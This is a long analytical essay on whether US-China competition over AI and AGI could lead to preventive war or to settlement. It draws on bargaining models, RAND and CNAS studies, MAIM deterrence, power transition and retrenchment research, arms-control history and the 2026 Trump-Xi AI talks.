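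AI could make it even harder for rival governments to judge who is ahead. A government whose model can break into its rival's networks can't prove it without showing the rival which flaws to repair. American companies hold back their strongest models for a while, and China kept its largest supercomputers off the TOP500 for years. Either government could therefore overestimate its own strength in a crisis and demand too much, which could lead to war. Such a war would result from doubt about who was ahead, and that doubt could exist even if the American lead were growing.

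### What leaders would have to believe about AI

An ordinary improvement in AI is unlikely to cause a shift as large as these models require, so most of the writing on preventive war over AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash asked whether the prospect of AGI might tempt a state to attack.

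They looked at the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders already thought a conflict with the rival was inevitable. The first three closely match the parts of the two-round model. The fourth affects the value of waiting, because a government that expects a war anyway gives up less by starting one.

According to the final version of the study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. Clark concludes that officials who are persuaded that AI is immensely powerful may be more willing to start a war over it. If AI spreads through armies and economies as slowly as Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion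 implies, a country that is behind will have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash rate the probability of war as low in absolute terms. To attack, a leader would need to believe that the shift was decisive, that force could prevent it, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war. Each of these beliefs is easy to doubt.

The final report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds an attack relatively more likely if a country is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent one. This is plausible because a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack before anyone knows whether its rival's project will succeed, while a country that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have better weapons as a result. If the finding is right, the United States would be more likely to attack if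 it were losing a decisive lead in AI than if it had never had one.

There is a little evidence that beliefs have the expected effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants had to recommend an American response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of what a president would do.

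Chinese leaders may not hold these beliefs. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley. It also argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might take a long time or fail. A government that shared this view would see much less reason to attack a rival's project.

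### What nuclear weapons change

Thirty years after his first article, Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that even AGI would not cancel the main effect of nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so even an attacker with a much larger economy or much better drones can't safely invade a nuclear power. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, but its weapons make an invasion too dangerous.

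AGI would end this protection only if it let a country destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them on the way. Suppose an attacker has to hit 300 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all is about 5%. A real attack would be harder, because some launchers are on submarines and trucks that keep moving, the defender can add decoys, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because a country could send warheads by undersea drone or smuggle them in.

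In the two-round model, nuclear weapons could raise c far above 0.5. They also limit how far q can fall in a dispute over a country's survival. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can win if it cares more, so an advantage in computing power matters less.

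The protection is weaker for territory that neither side would risk its cities for. Fearon accepts that the first army to use AGI well might seize some of that territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in a war over Taiwan. But he expects AI to help defenders more on the whole, because attackers must cross open ground where improved sensors can find them.

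AI might also give an advantage to whoever strikes first in a crisis. Powell shows that this is another form of the commitment problem, because a government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. As before, if war would destroy a fifth of the value, a country's chance of winning has to be more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked for this to lead to war. AI that could shut down an enemy's radar and communications would widen that gap. Fearon suggests that cyber weapons could have the opposite effect, since a commander who suspects intruders in his own networks can't be confident that a complicated attack will work.

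*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from Fearon's 1995 article but argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In terms of the two-round model, this view differs from Fearon's later one over the worst possible result of the second round. In the model that result is zero, when the declining side gets none of the prize, but leaders might expect something worse, such as foreign domination, which would mean a loss of L. With p at 0.7 and c at 0.5, they would then attack if L were above 0.1 and q below 0.4.

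That would undo the reassuring result for c = 0.5. But the harm from a nuclear war could be far greater than half the value of a single prize. If c were 5, L would have to exceed 4.6, so leaders would have to think living under their rival's power was nearly as bad as the nuclear war. Some governments might think so, particularly if they expected the rival to remove them from power.

They might also be wrong about the danger. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments careless. Fearon's account of secrecy supports Kreps's case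 for openness, which would make miscalculation less likely, but Powell's model counts against her case for speed, because a faster shift in power is harder to bargain over.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the temptation to attack preventively to keep the peace, while most writers on the subject treat it as a danger to reduce. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that because each government knows this, none should try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

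Sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. To prevent accidental escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals tell each other in advance what steps they might take, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside them. If the threat of sabotage works, neither side's strength suddenly collapses, and neither has a reason to start a larger war.

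Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than MAIM, because a government retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, it would have to judge in advance that a training run was going to produce superintelligence, although from outside it might look like any other large run. The government could end up attacking a company that was building an ordinary chatbot, or waiting for proof until it might be too late to act.

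The threat also depends on what China believes. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American projects closely, because American companies are unlikely to have good enough security to stop it. China would then have a fairly accurate idea of what those projects could do. But the paper also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay doubtful, China may not threaten sabotage until an American project has succeeded.

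Sabotage may also not work. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had large and lasting strategic effects, because attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do and to find enough experts to carry out many at once. In the two-round model, sabotage that prevents the decline with probability s is worth about s(p − q). If p is 0.7, q is 0.3 and s is 0.25, it is worth 0.1. A government that expected to lose more than that from retaliation would do better not to sabotage the project. AI agents could change the calculation by doing work that now needs scarce human experts.

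Several critics reject the approach altogether. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI systems harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Mueller's earlier chapter adds that retaliation is hard to rely on because the victim of covert sabotage may not know who was responsible.

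The two camps give opposite advice about data centres. MAIM works only if rivals can damage them, while the RAND study of preventive attack recommends that governments spread them out, harden them and build spares. Hardening makes sense because an attack that is unlikely to succeed is less tempting. But it takes years, and a rival that relied on sabotage would have a reason to attack before the work was finished. This small commitment problem would matter only if the rival was already very afraid of American AI, and in that case leaving the data centres exposed would be dangerous too.

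### Attacks on data centres

Iran has already attacked data centres, though for a different reason. In March 2026 its drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then named dozens of other targets, including Microsoft and Google sites.

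Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an American AI project, so its attacks are weak evidence that a country would start a war to stop one. They do show that drones can reach large commercial data centres and that at least one government is willing to hit them. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest new sites to become valuable targets and think that new hubs could change defence planning in the Indo-Pacific. The attacks had no visible effect on the American lead in AI computing. The American share of new AI computing power was higher in the first half of 2026 than in 2025.

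In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes says that if a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI, or close to it, before the United States, he thinks Washington should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Such strikes could come before China had finished the system. Stokes wants Washington to rehearse how it would decide whether to act against a Chinese AGI project, and by what means. Officials would have to choose the sites and the weapons, and weigh the risk of escalation.

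A strike on one data centre would destroy little of a country's AI computing power. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 4% of America's, and Huawei's site at Horinger has about 3% of China's. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that a country falls about 3.25 months behind each time its computing power halves. At that rate, an attacker would have to destroy about 72% of a country's AI computing power to set it back six months. That would mean hitting many sites across a nuclear-armed country the size of a continent, which would be hard to present as a limited strike.

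A strike could matter more if only one company were close to AGI and its training run depended on one site. Even then, the company might keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere and finish training on other chips. The CNAS report also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Any trailing country would probably prefer theft to bombing, because theft could restore the balance at a much lower risk of war.

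### Whether a slow loss of rank is enough

LineShine is only 22% faster than El Capitan on the TOP500's main test, and nobody has shown that this changes either country's chance of winning a war. When China led that list from 2013 to 2017, the United States responded by imposing an export control and building faster machines. This is useful evidence because the United States had actually lost the top rank to a rival. But few leaders thought the fastest scientific computer would decide a war, so the episode can't show how they would react to losing a lead they thought was decisive.

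A decline in scientific computing is also hard to foresee or stop. Outsiders learned of China's probable lead in 2021 from research papers. If the United States destroyed LineShine, the engineers who developed it in about three years would still know how to build another.

Losing the lead in AI computing would be more serious, but it would probably be slow. In the most worrying forecast in the chip debate, China approaches parity in chipmaking within a decade. If this cut the American chance of winning a war from 70% to 50%, which is a generous assumption about how much computing matters, the two-round model would still predict no attack, because 50% is above the threshold of 40%. Powell's condition wouldn't be met either, even if the whole fall happened in one round and war destroyed only a fifth of the value. Spread over ten years, the fall would be two percentage points a year.

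The conditions could hold if AI sped up its own development so much that a lead of a few months became decisive. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are about six to nine months behind the best American ones, so China would face the sudden decline. That is why MAIM is largely a theory about what China might do to American data centres. But China's long-run prospects in chips give it a reason to be patient. If its leaders expect to close much of the gap after 2030, they have less to gain from an earlier war, unless they think the contest will be over by then.

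## The argument that losing the lead would push the two powers to a settlement

A country that expects to fall behind can also try to settle with its rival. It might do so because it finds the rival's demands tolerable, lacks the resources to meet all its commitments, or fears a danger that threatens both countries, such as AI that escapes human control. Any settlement still faces the commitment problem, which is that a country that grows stronger may break promises it made when it was weaker.

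### When a rising power accepts the rules

The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He saw the world as a hierarchy in which the strongest country shapes the rules of trade and diplomacy, and many other countries do well under those rules. A rising country that is satisfied with the rules has little reason to fight over them, even when it becomes the strongest. The danger of war comes when a dissatisfied country draws level with the leader. In Organski's theory the rising country starts the war to change the rules, unlike a preventive war, which the declining country starts.

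Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) on rivalries between great powers since 1860. When one rival was overtaking the other, five of the ten cases led to major war. When the two were clearly unequal, or equal with neither overtaking the other, none of the ten cases did. The sample is small, and the same few countries appear repeatedly. But the five overtakings that did not lead to major war suggest that equality alone does not cause one.

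The standard example of a peaceful transition is Britain's adjustment to American power. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration of the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain accepted. In 1901 it gave up its right to an equal say over any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British judge on the tribunal that settled Alaska's border sided with the Americans, which infuriated Canada. By 1906 the Royal Navy had withdrawn most of its warships from American waters.

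Organski's followers explain this by saying that the United States was satisfied with the existing international order. It sold goods to the British Empire, borrowed in London and traded across seas that the Royal Navy kept open. Its demands were also limited to the Western Hemisphere, so Britain could meet them without endangering itself. But Britain also had reason to compromise because Germany was building a fleet close to British shores, and ships withdrawn from the Caribbean could serve in the North Sea. The United States today has no rival more threatening than China, so conceding to China would not free American forces for a more urgent contest.

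China only partly resembles the America of 1900. It has grown rich by trading under the existing rules, but it claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea. In September 2026 Xi Jinping called for a relationship based mainly on cooperation, with "moderate competition" (Global Times, *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action*, 2026). A dissatisfied power would have good reason to say the same, since threats would unite its rivals. This is a weak point of the theory, because researchers struggle to measure satisfaction in advance and can be tempted to decide afterwards that any country that kept the peace must have been satisfied.

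Equality is also hard to measure. Later researchers usually treat two countries as near equals when the challenger has between 80% and 120% of the leader's power. At market exchange rates, China's economy is a little under two-thirds the size of America's, still below this dangerous range. After adjusting for China's lower prices, it is about 30% larger than America's, already above the range. First place on the TOP500 hardly matters here, because the theory concerns a country's whole power.

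*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI may change the sources of national power, though scholars have treated it as a single capability or a matter for one sector. Power transition theory derives a country's power from its population, its economic productivity and its government's ability to mobilise resources. AI that did the work of millions of people would affect all three, and might be especially valuable to China, whose workforce is shrinking. The paper's argument is conceptual and does not show which country will gain more.

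AI's effect on growth could change how quickly a challenger overtakes the leader, or whether it does so at all. If the challenger grows two percentage points a year faster, it takes about 20 years to go from 80% of the leader's power to 120%. If AI widened the difference to ten points, it would take about four years. The two countries would spend less time as near equals, but they would also have less time to adjust to each other, and Robert Powell's bargaining models suggest that fast shifts in power are the dangerous ones. If AI instead raised American growth by two points and left China's unchanged, China would never catch up.

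### Declining powers that cut back

A declining power retrenches when it reduces its commitments and spending to match its means. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compared 18 cases of great powers in decline since 1870 and found that retrenchment was common and often worked, although many people fear that it invites attack. The study counted a case whenever a great power dropped in the ranking of countries by share of world production and stayed down for at least five years.

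*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center summary of the research, reports that between 11 and 15 of the 18 declining powers retrenched, depending on how strictly one defines it. War broke out around the time of the change in rank in only one to four cases. Over five years, declining powers raised military spending by 2.2% on average, while other great powers raised it by 8.4%. Declining powers were also 26% less likely to start a dispute with another state. Those in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, about twice the usual number.

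The evidence that retrenchment restores a country's position is weaker. Six of the 15 powers that retrenched regained their old rank, while none of the three other powers did. If every declining power had the same 40% chance of recovering, all three would fail about 22% of the time by luck. The powers that retrenched may also have faced milder threats, which would have made it safer to cut back and easier to recover.

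MacDonald and Parent's selection of cases has drawn criticism too. They later revised the list to 16 cases, none of them American. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, points out that a ranking by production misses the American troubles of the 1970s and the disasters of Mao's China. He would have looked for periods when leaders were arguing about their country's decline, because governments act on what they believe. China became more aggressive after the Great Leap Forward, attacking India in 1962, but reconciled with the United States after the worst of the Cultural Revolution. Zelikow expects a longer list would still support the main argument.

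He also warns that a successful recovery can be dangerous. Russia retrenched after its defeat by Japan in 1905, settling old quarrels with Britain and rebuilding its finances. In 1912 it began a large military programme due to finish in 1917. Russian ministers, who had backed down in several Balkan crises, felt strong enough to stand firm in 1914. The recovery also frightened Germany. If the United States cut back for a decade and then regained its lead quickly, China might react as Germany did.

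Most of these cases predate nuclear weapons, and none involves a technology that changes as fast as AI. Nuclear weapons probably strengthen the case for a peaceful decline, since a country with a secure arsenal can give up distant commitments without risking invasion. The speed of AI is a harder problem for the argument. MacDonald and Parent found that countries retrenched more when they fell faster, which seems to contradict Powell's finding that fast shifts can cause war. But they studied changes in economic rank, which take years and give a government time to cut budgets and sign treaties. Their results can't show what leaders would do if a military advantage disappeared in a few months.

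Retrenchment does not have to mean a settlement with China either, because only retrenchment in Asia would amount to accommodating China. MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, describe America's decline as modest and want the country to leave more of the Middle East's defence to local states, partly because deployments there get in the way of competing with China. Britain's withdrawal from the Caribbean similarly helped the Royal Navy prepare for Germany.

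### Glaser's bargain

The American political scientist Charles Glaser proposed such a settlement in *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015). The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would peacefully resolve its disputes in the South China and East China Seas and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia.

Glaser relies on a finding from bargaining theory that war is more likely when a country's share of the benefits is far from its share of power. For example, a rising power might hold 30% of what is in dispute, have a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war, and lose the equivalent of 10% by fighting. War would be worth 40% to it, so it would have a reason to fight. A concession that raised its share to 40% would remove that reason. If its chance of winning were higher, the concession would have to be larger.

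Conceding to a rising power only works if its aims are limited. Otherwise it might use each concession to prepare for its next demand. Glaser would therefore ask China for concessions in return. A government that wanted to push the United States out of Asia would be reluctant to give up its maritime claims or endorse American bases, so agreeing to do both would be evidence of more modest goals. He accepts that the bargain could still make China doubt American resolve, alarm Japan and sacrifice the freedom of people in Taiwan, and he calls the choice between it and existing policy a close one.

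His critics think the concessions are too large and the benefits too uncertain. The Diplomat's *Getting Real About Taiwan* (2011), which responds to an earlier version of the argument, compares such concessions to an appetiser that leaves an ambitious power wanting more. Paal (2011) argues in *Accommodation Will Not Work* that Washington cannot stop selling arms to Taiwan while China builds up its forces across the strait. Another critic, in The Diplomat (2015), thinks such proposals made more sense before about 2008.

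The commitment problem is also worse for the United States. If it abandoned Taiwan and China took the island, Washington could never reverse its concession, but China could revive its maritime claims whenever it felt strong enough. Carrying out the deal in stages might reduce that risk, but Glaser himself warns that if Taiwan saw American support fading, it might declare independence while it still expected help, just as Beijing began to doubt that help would come.

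The 2026 summits did not come close to this bargain. In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Donald Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Earlier presidents had taken the same position while selling Taiwan weapons. In 2015, Glaser also judged Taiwan a secondary American interest, a view that is harder to defend now that Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

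### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Countries that agree on little else might still cooperate against a shared danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies when this would happen. In its model, two countries each choose between a cautious pace of development and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a benefit A, and the second receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x.

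If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse of AI, loss of control over it and war. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated.

The table shows one country's payoffs if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 80, or 24.

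| What the two countries do | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| This country is cautious alone | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c, the shared harm from acceleration, is 10, a country can raise its payoff from 60 to 74 by breaking an agreement to be cautious. When c is 30, breaking the agreement would lower its payoff to 54, so neither country has a reason to cheat. But it is also stable for both countries to accelerate, because a country that slows down alone still suffers the shared harm and probably comes second.

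Each country therefore needs to be confident that its rival will be cautious. In this model, the confidence required is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the cost, c. If the gain is 24 and c is 30, a country should slow down only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that its rival will too. If c were 60, a 40% chance would be enough. Shared fear of AI helps a settlement partly because it lowers the trust each side needs.

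A slowdown is easier to sustain if the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. Suppose that the shared cost, c, is 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and that earnings before AGI are the same at either pace. A country that cheats gains 24 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it brings on the shared cost for certain. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the rival notices after one round, the cheating country gains 2.4 on average and loses 10. Cooperation would break down if the chance of AGI arriving in a round rose above about 42%. A slowdown is therefore easier to agree on while AGI seems distant, but leaders may see less need for one then.

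The money companies can earn before AGI probably makes cooperation harder. A company that races ahead can sell its better models immediately, so a cautious one loses revenue even if AGI never comes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated contests. In the basic version of its model, each side sabotages the other. Repeating the game, adding powerful new weapons or allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root finds a path towards cooperation only after adding dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of AI to other actors.

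The results of Abraham and colleagues depend on both countries judging the danger in the same way. If Washington put c at 30 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would still want to accelerate, and Washington would have to follow if it knew this. The results also depend on the second country to build AGI getting less than the first. Chinese companies have done well by following American ones closely, so coming second may be worth more than the paper assumes. A smaller gap between A and B would make a slowdown easier for both countries.

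### Why verification is hard

A threat to punish cheating works only if each country can detect when the other cheats. In the repeated example, a country would gain by cheating if it could hide the cheating for six rounds, because AGI would then have a 47% chance of arriving before the rival responded.

Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, and they can also find large data centres, such as Huawei's at Horinger, but smaller stocks of chips are much harder to find. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is larger than the whole of Colossus 2.

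Even a perfect count of chips would not show how they were being used. The same chips can run a model for customers by day and train a new one at night. A limit on computing power would also loosen as researchers found ways to train equally good models with less. In RAND's model, the forbidden act is neglecting safety to go faster, which has no visible sign. An inspector would have to see the tests a company had run and how its staff had responded to the results.

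Inspection on that scale would expose the secrets that make a lead valuable. Inspectors who could confirm that a training run followed the rules might also learn how to copy it. Chips could record how much they are used and report only that, but each government would need to trust that the other had not tampered with its chips.

Abraham and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves. It also shows how such restraint can fail, because the treaty has no inspection system and the Soviet Union built a huge secret weapons programme after signing it in 1972.

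Some proposals avoid the problem by being less ambitious. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND predicts that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. If so, neither country will face a single moment when it must act or lose. He wants both governments to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to cooperate against dangers such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. Each would also gather better intelligence on the other's progress, harden and disperse its data centres, and keep investing to avoid falling far behind.

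This settlement would set rules for how the two powers compete without limiting the speed of development. A promise not to attack is easy to break, but a country with well-protected data centres loses less if its rival breaks it. The plan would do little about the danger in RAND's model, which comes from acceleration itself. It also depends on Mazarr being right that progress will be gradual, and he accepts that even then, leaders who expected a sudden change might act dangerously.

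### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The AI talks of 2026 resemble Mazarr's proposal more than a mutual slowdown. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China's Foreign Ministry published a similar account. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

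Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a November speech, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could eventually help with verification, since inspectors would need tests that both governments trusted.

The results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are harder to establish. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". It also reports Xi's view, which was not a joint commitment, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce* was written just after the summit.

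Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks.

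| Subject | Form of the record |
|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI's risks and benefits | Written accounts from both governments, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written accounts from both governments, September |
| Keeping AI under human control | Chinese written account of Xi's remarks, November |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, November |
| People involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November |
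| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks, November |

Spoken agreements can matter, but either government can later deny them or dispute what they meant. The military pledge would be hard to apply even if it were written down, because a commander who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision, though the machine has effectively made it. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower principle, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

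In 2026 the two governments were managing their rivalry, and neither gave up much. No written agreement from that year limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is useful whether or not they are racing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing objected.

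### Whether a leader or an equal has more reason to agree

The 2026 talks began while the American share of new AI computing power was rising, so they are not an example of a country settling because it was losing its lead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said in May that he doubted there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead, and that Washington would put American values into the rules and then spread them to the world.

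Trump drew a different conclusion from the same lead. After the September summit, he estimated the lead at a year or more, longer than most tests suggest, and ruled out slowing down. CBS News quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A country that is ahead may be happy to discuss safety but still refuse the inspections that a slowdown would need.

In RAND's model the two countries are equals, but a small change shows how a lead might matter. In the earlier example, each country could raise its chance of being first from 50% to 80% by accelerating alone, a gain of 24. If one country were so far ahead that accelerating raised its chance only from 95% to 98%, while its rival could go from 5% to 10%, the leader would gain 2.4 and the follower 4. Neither would then want to race if c were 10. By this reasoning, a slowdown becomes harder to agree on as the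 follower catches up, which counts against the idea that losing the lead would bring a settlement.

The history of nuclear arms control suggests that losing a lead can make a settlement easier to reach. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to build a bomb. The first treaty limits on the two countries' missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A weaker country may reject a deal that keeps it weaker, even if the alternative is dangerous. Once the two sides are equals, they can find terms that look fair to both.

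Both patterns could apply to AI. A country with a secure lead can safely slow down on its own, and a formal treaty is probably easier between equals. But equality in missiles lasted for years because missiles took years to build. If two countries had equally good AI models when negotiations began, one might be months ahead by the time they ended.

A leading AI company has shown restraint on a small scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay required no treaty or inspectors because Anthropic asked nothing of its rivals.

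Six weeks is between a sixth and a quarter of the American lead over China, so Chinese companies were unlikely to overtake Anthropic in that time. OpenAI was a closer competitor. Its best model was roughly level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic risked its own position in the American market more than the country's position against China.

The delay probably did little to slow AI as a whole. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A six-month pause would have a larger effect, but it would use up most or all of the American lead unless China paused too.

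## How chip controls and dependence on Taiwan shape China's choices

China is behind in AI computing, so Beijing probably worries more than Washington about losing ground. American policy gives Chinese leaders good reason to worry, since part of its aim, according to CSIS, is to push China back as far as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese leaders therefore can't expect the controls to end once Americans feel safe. The United States could cause a dangerous decline in China while trying to avoid its own, and the danger is greatest over Taiwan and its chip factories.

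### Copeland's trade expectations theory

Liberal scholars of international relations argue that countries that trade a lot avoid war because they would lose the trade. Realists reply that a country that depends on imports is vulnerable and may use force to secure what it needs. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both claims.

The American political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He added a variable, "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment" (quoted by H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholars' forum). A dependent country that expects trade to continue has a lot to lose from war. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, it may prefer to fight while it still has the means.

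In a simple version of the theory, staying at peace is worth tB − (1 − t)A, where t is the chance that trade continues, B is the benefit if it does, and A is the harm if it stops. In the table, B is 10 and A is 30 for a very dependent country, and B is 3 and A is 5 for a less dependent one.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace, very dependent country | Value of peace, less dependent country |
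|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2.2 |
| 50% | −10 | −1 |
| 10% | −26 | −4.2 |

Suppose that war is worth −8 to either country. The very dependent country attacks only if it thinks trade has less than a 55% chance of continuing. The less dependent country never attacks, because even a complete cut-off is worth −5 to it, which is better than war.

Copeland tested the theory on about 40 episodes among the great powers. Monteiro and Debs object that such work does not explain how expectations arise from objective features of the international system. Without such an explanation, a historian may be tempted to infer from a decision to go to war that leaders were pessimistic about trade.

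### Japan and the oil embargo of 1940–41

Japan had very little oil of its own. In the 1930s it bought about half its crude oil from the United States and a quarter from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, according to the Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025). Many histories put the American share at around 80% by 1940. By then Japan had been fighting a large war in China for three years.

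Washington cut the supply in steps. In July 1940 it restricted exports of high-octane aviation fuel and the best scrap metal. Japan got around the fuel limit by buying petrol just below the octane threshold, much as Nvidia later designed chips just below American performance limits. In September, as Japanese troops moved into northern Indochina, Washington stopped all exports of scrap iron and steel. Japan asked the Dutch East Indies for much more oil, but the talks failed in June 1941.

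The following month Japan occupied southern Indochina, and President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Japan could no longer pay for American oil without a licence, and officials did not grant one. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also stopped trading with Japan. The Japanese navy had enough fuel for perhaps two years, while American shipyards were building a much larger fleet. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

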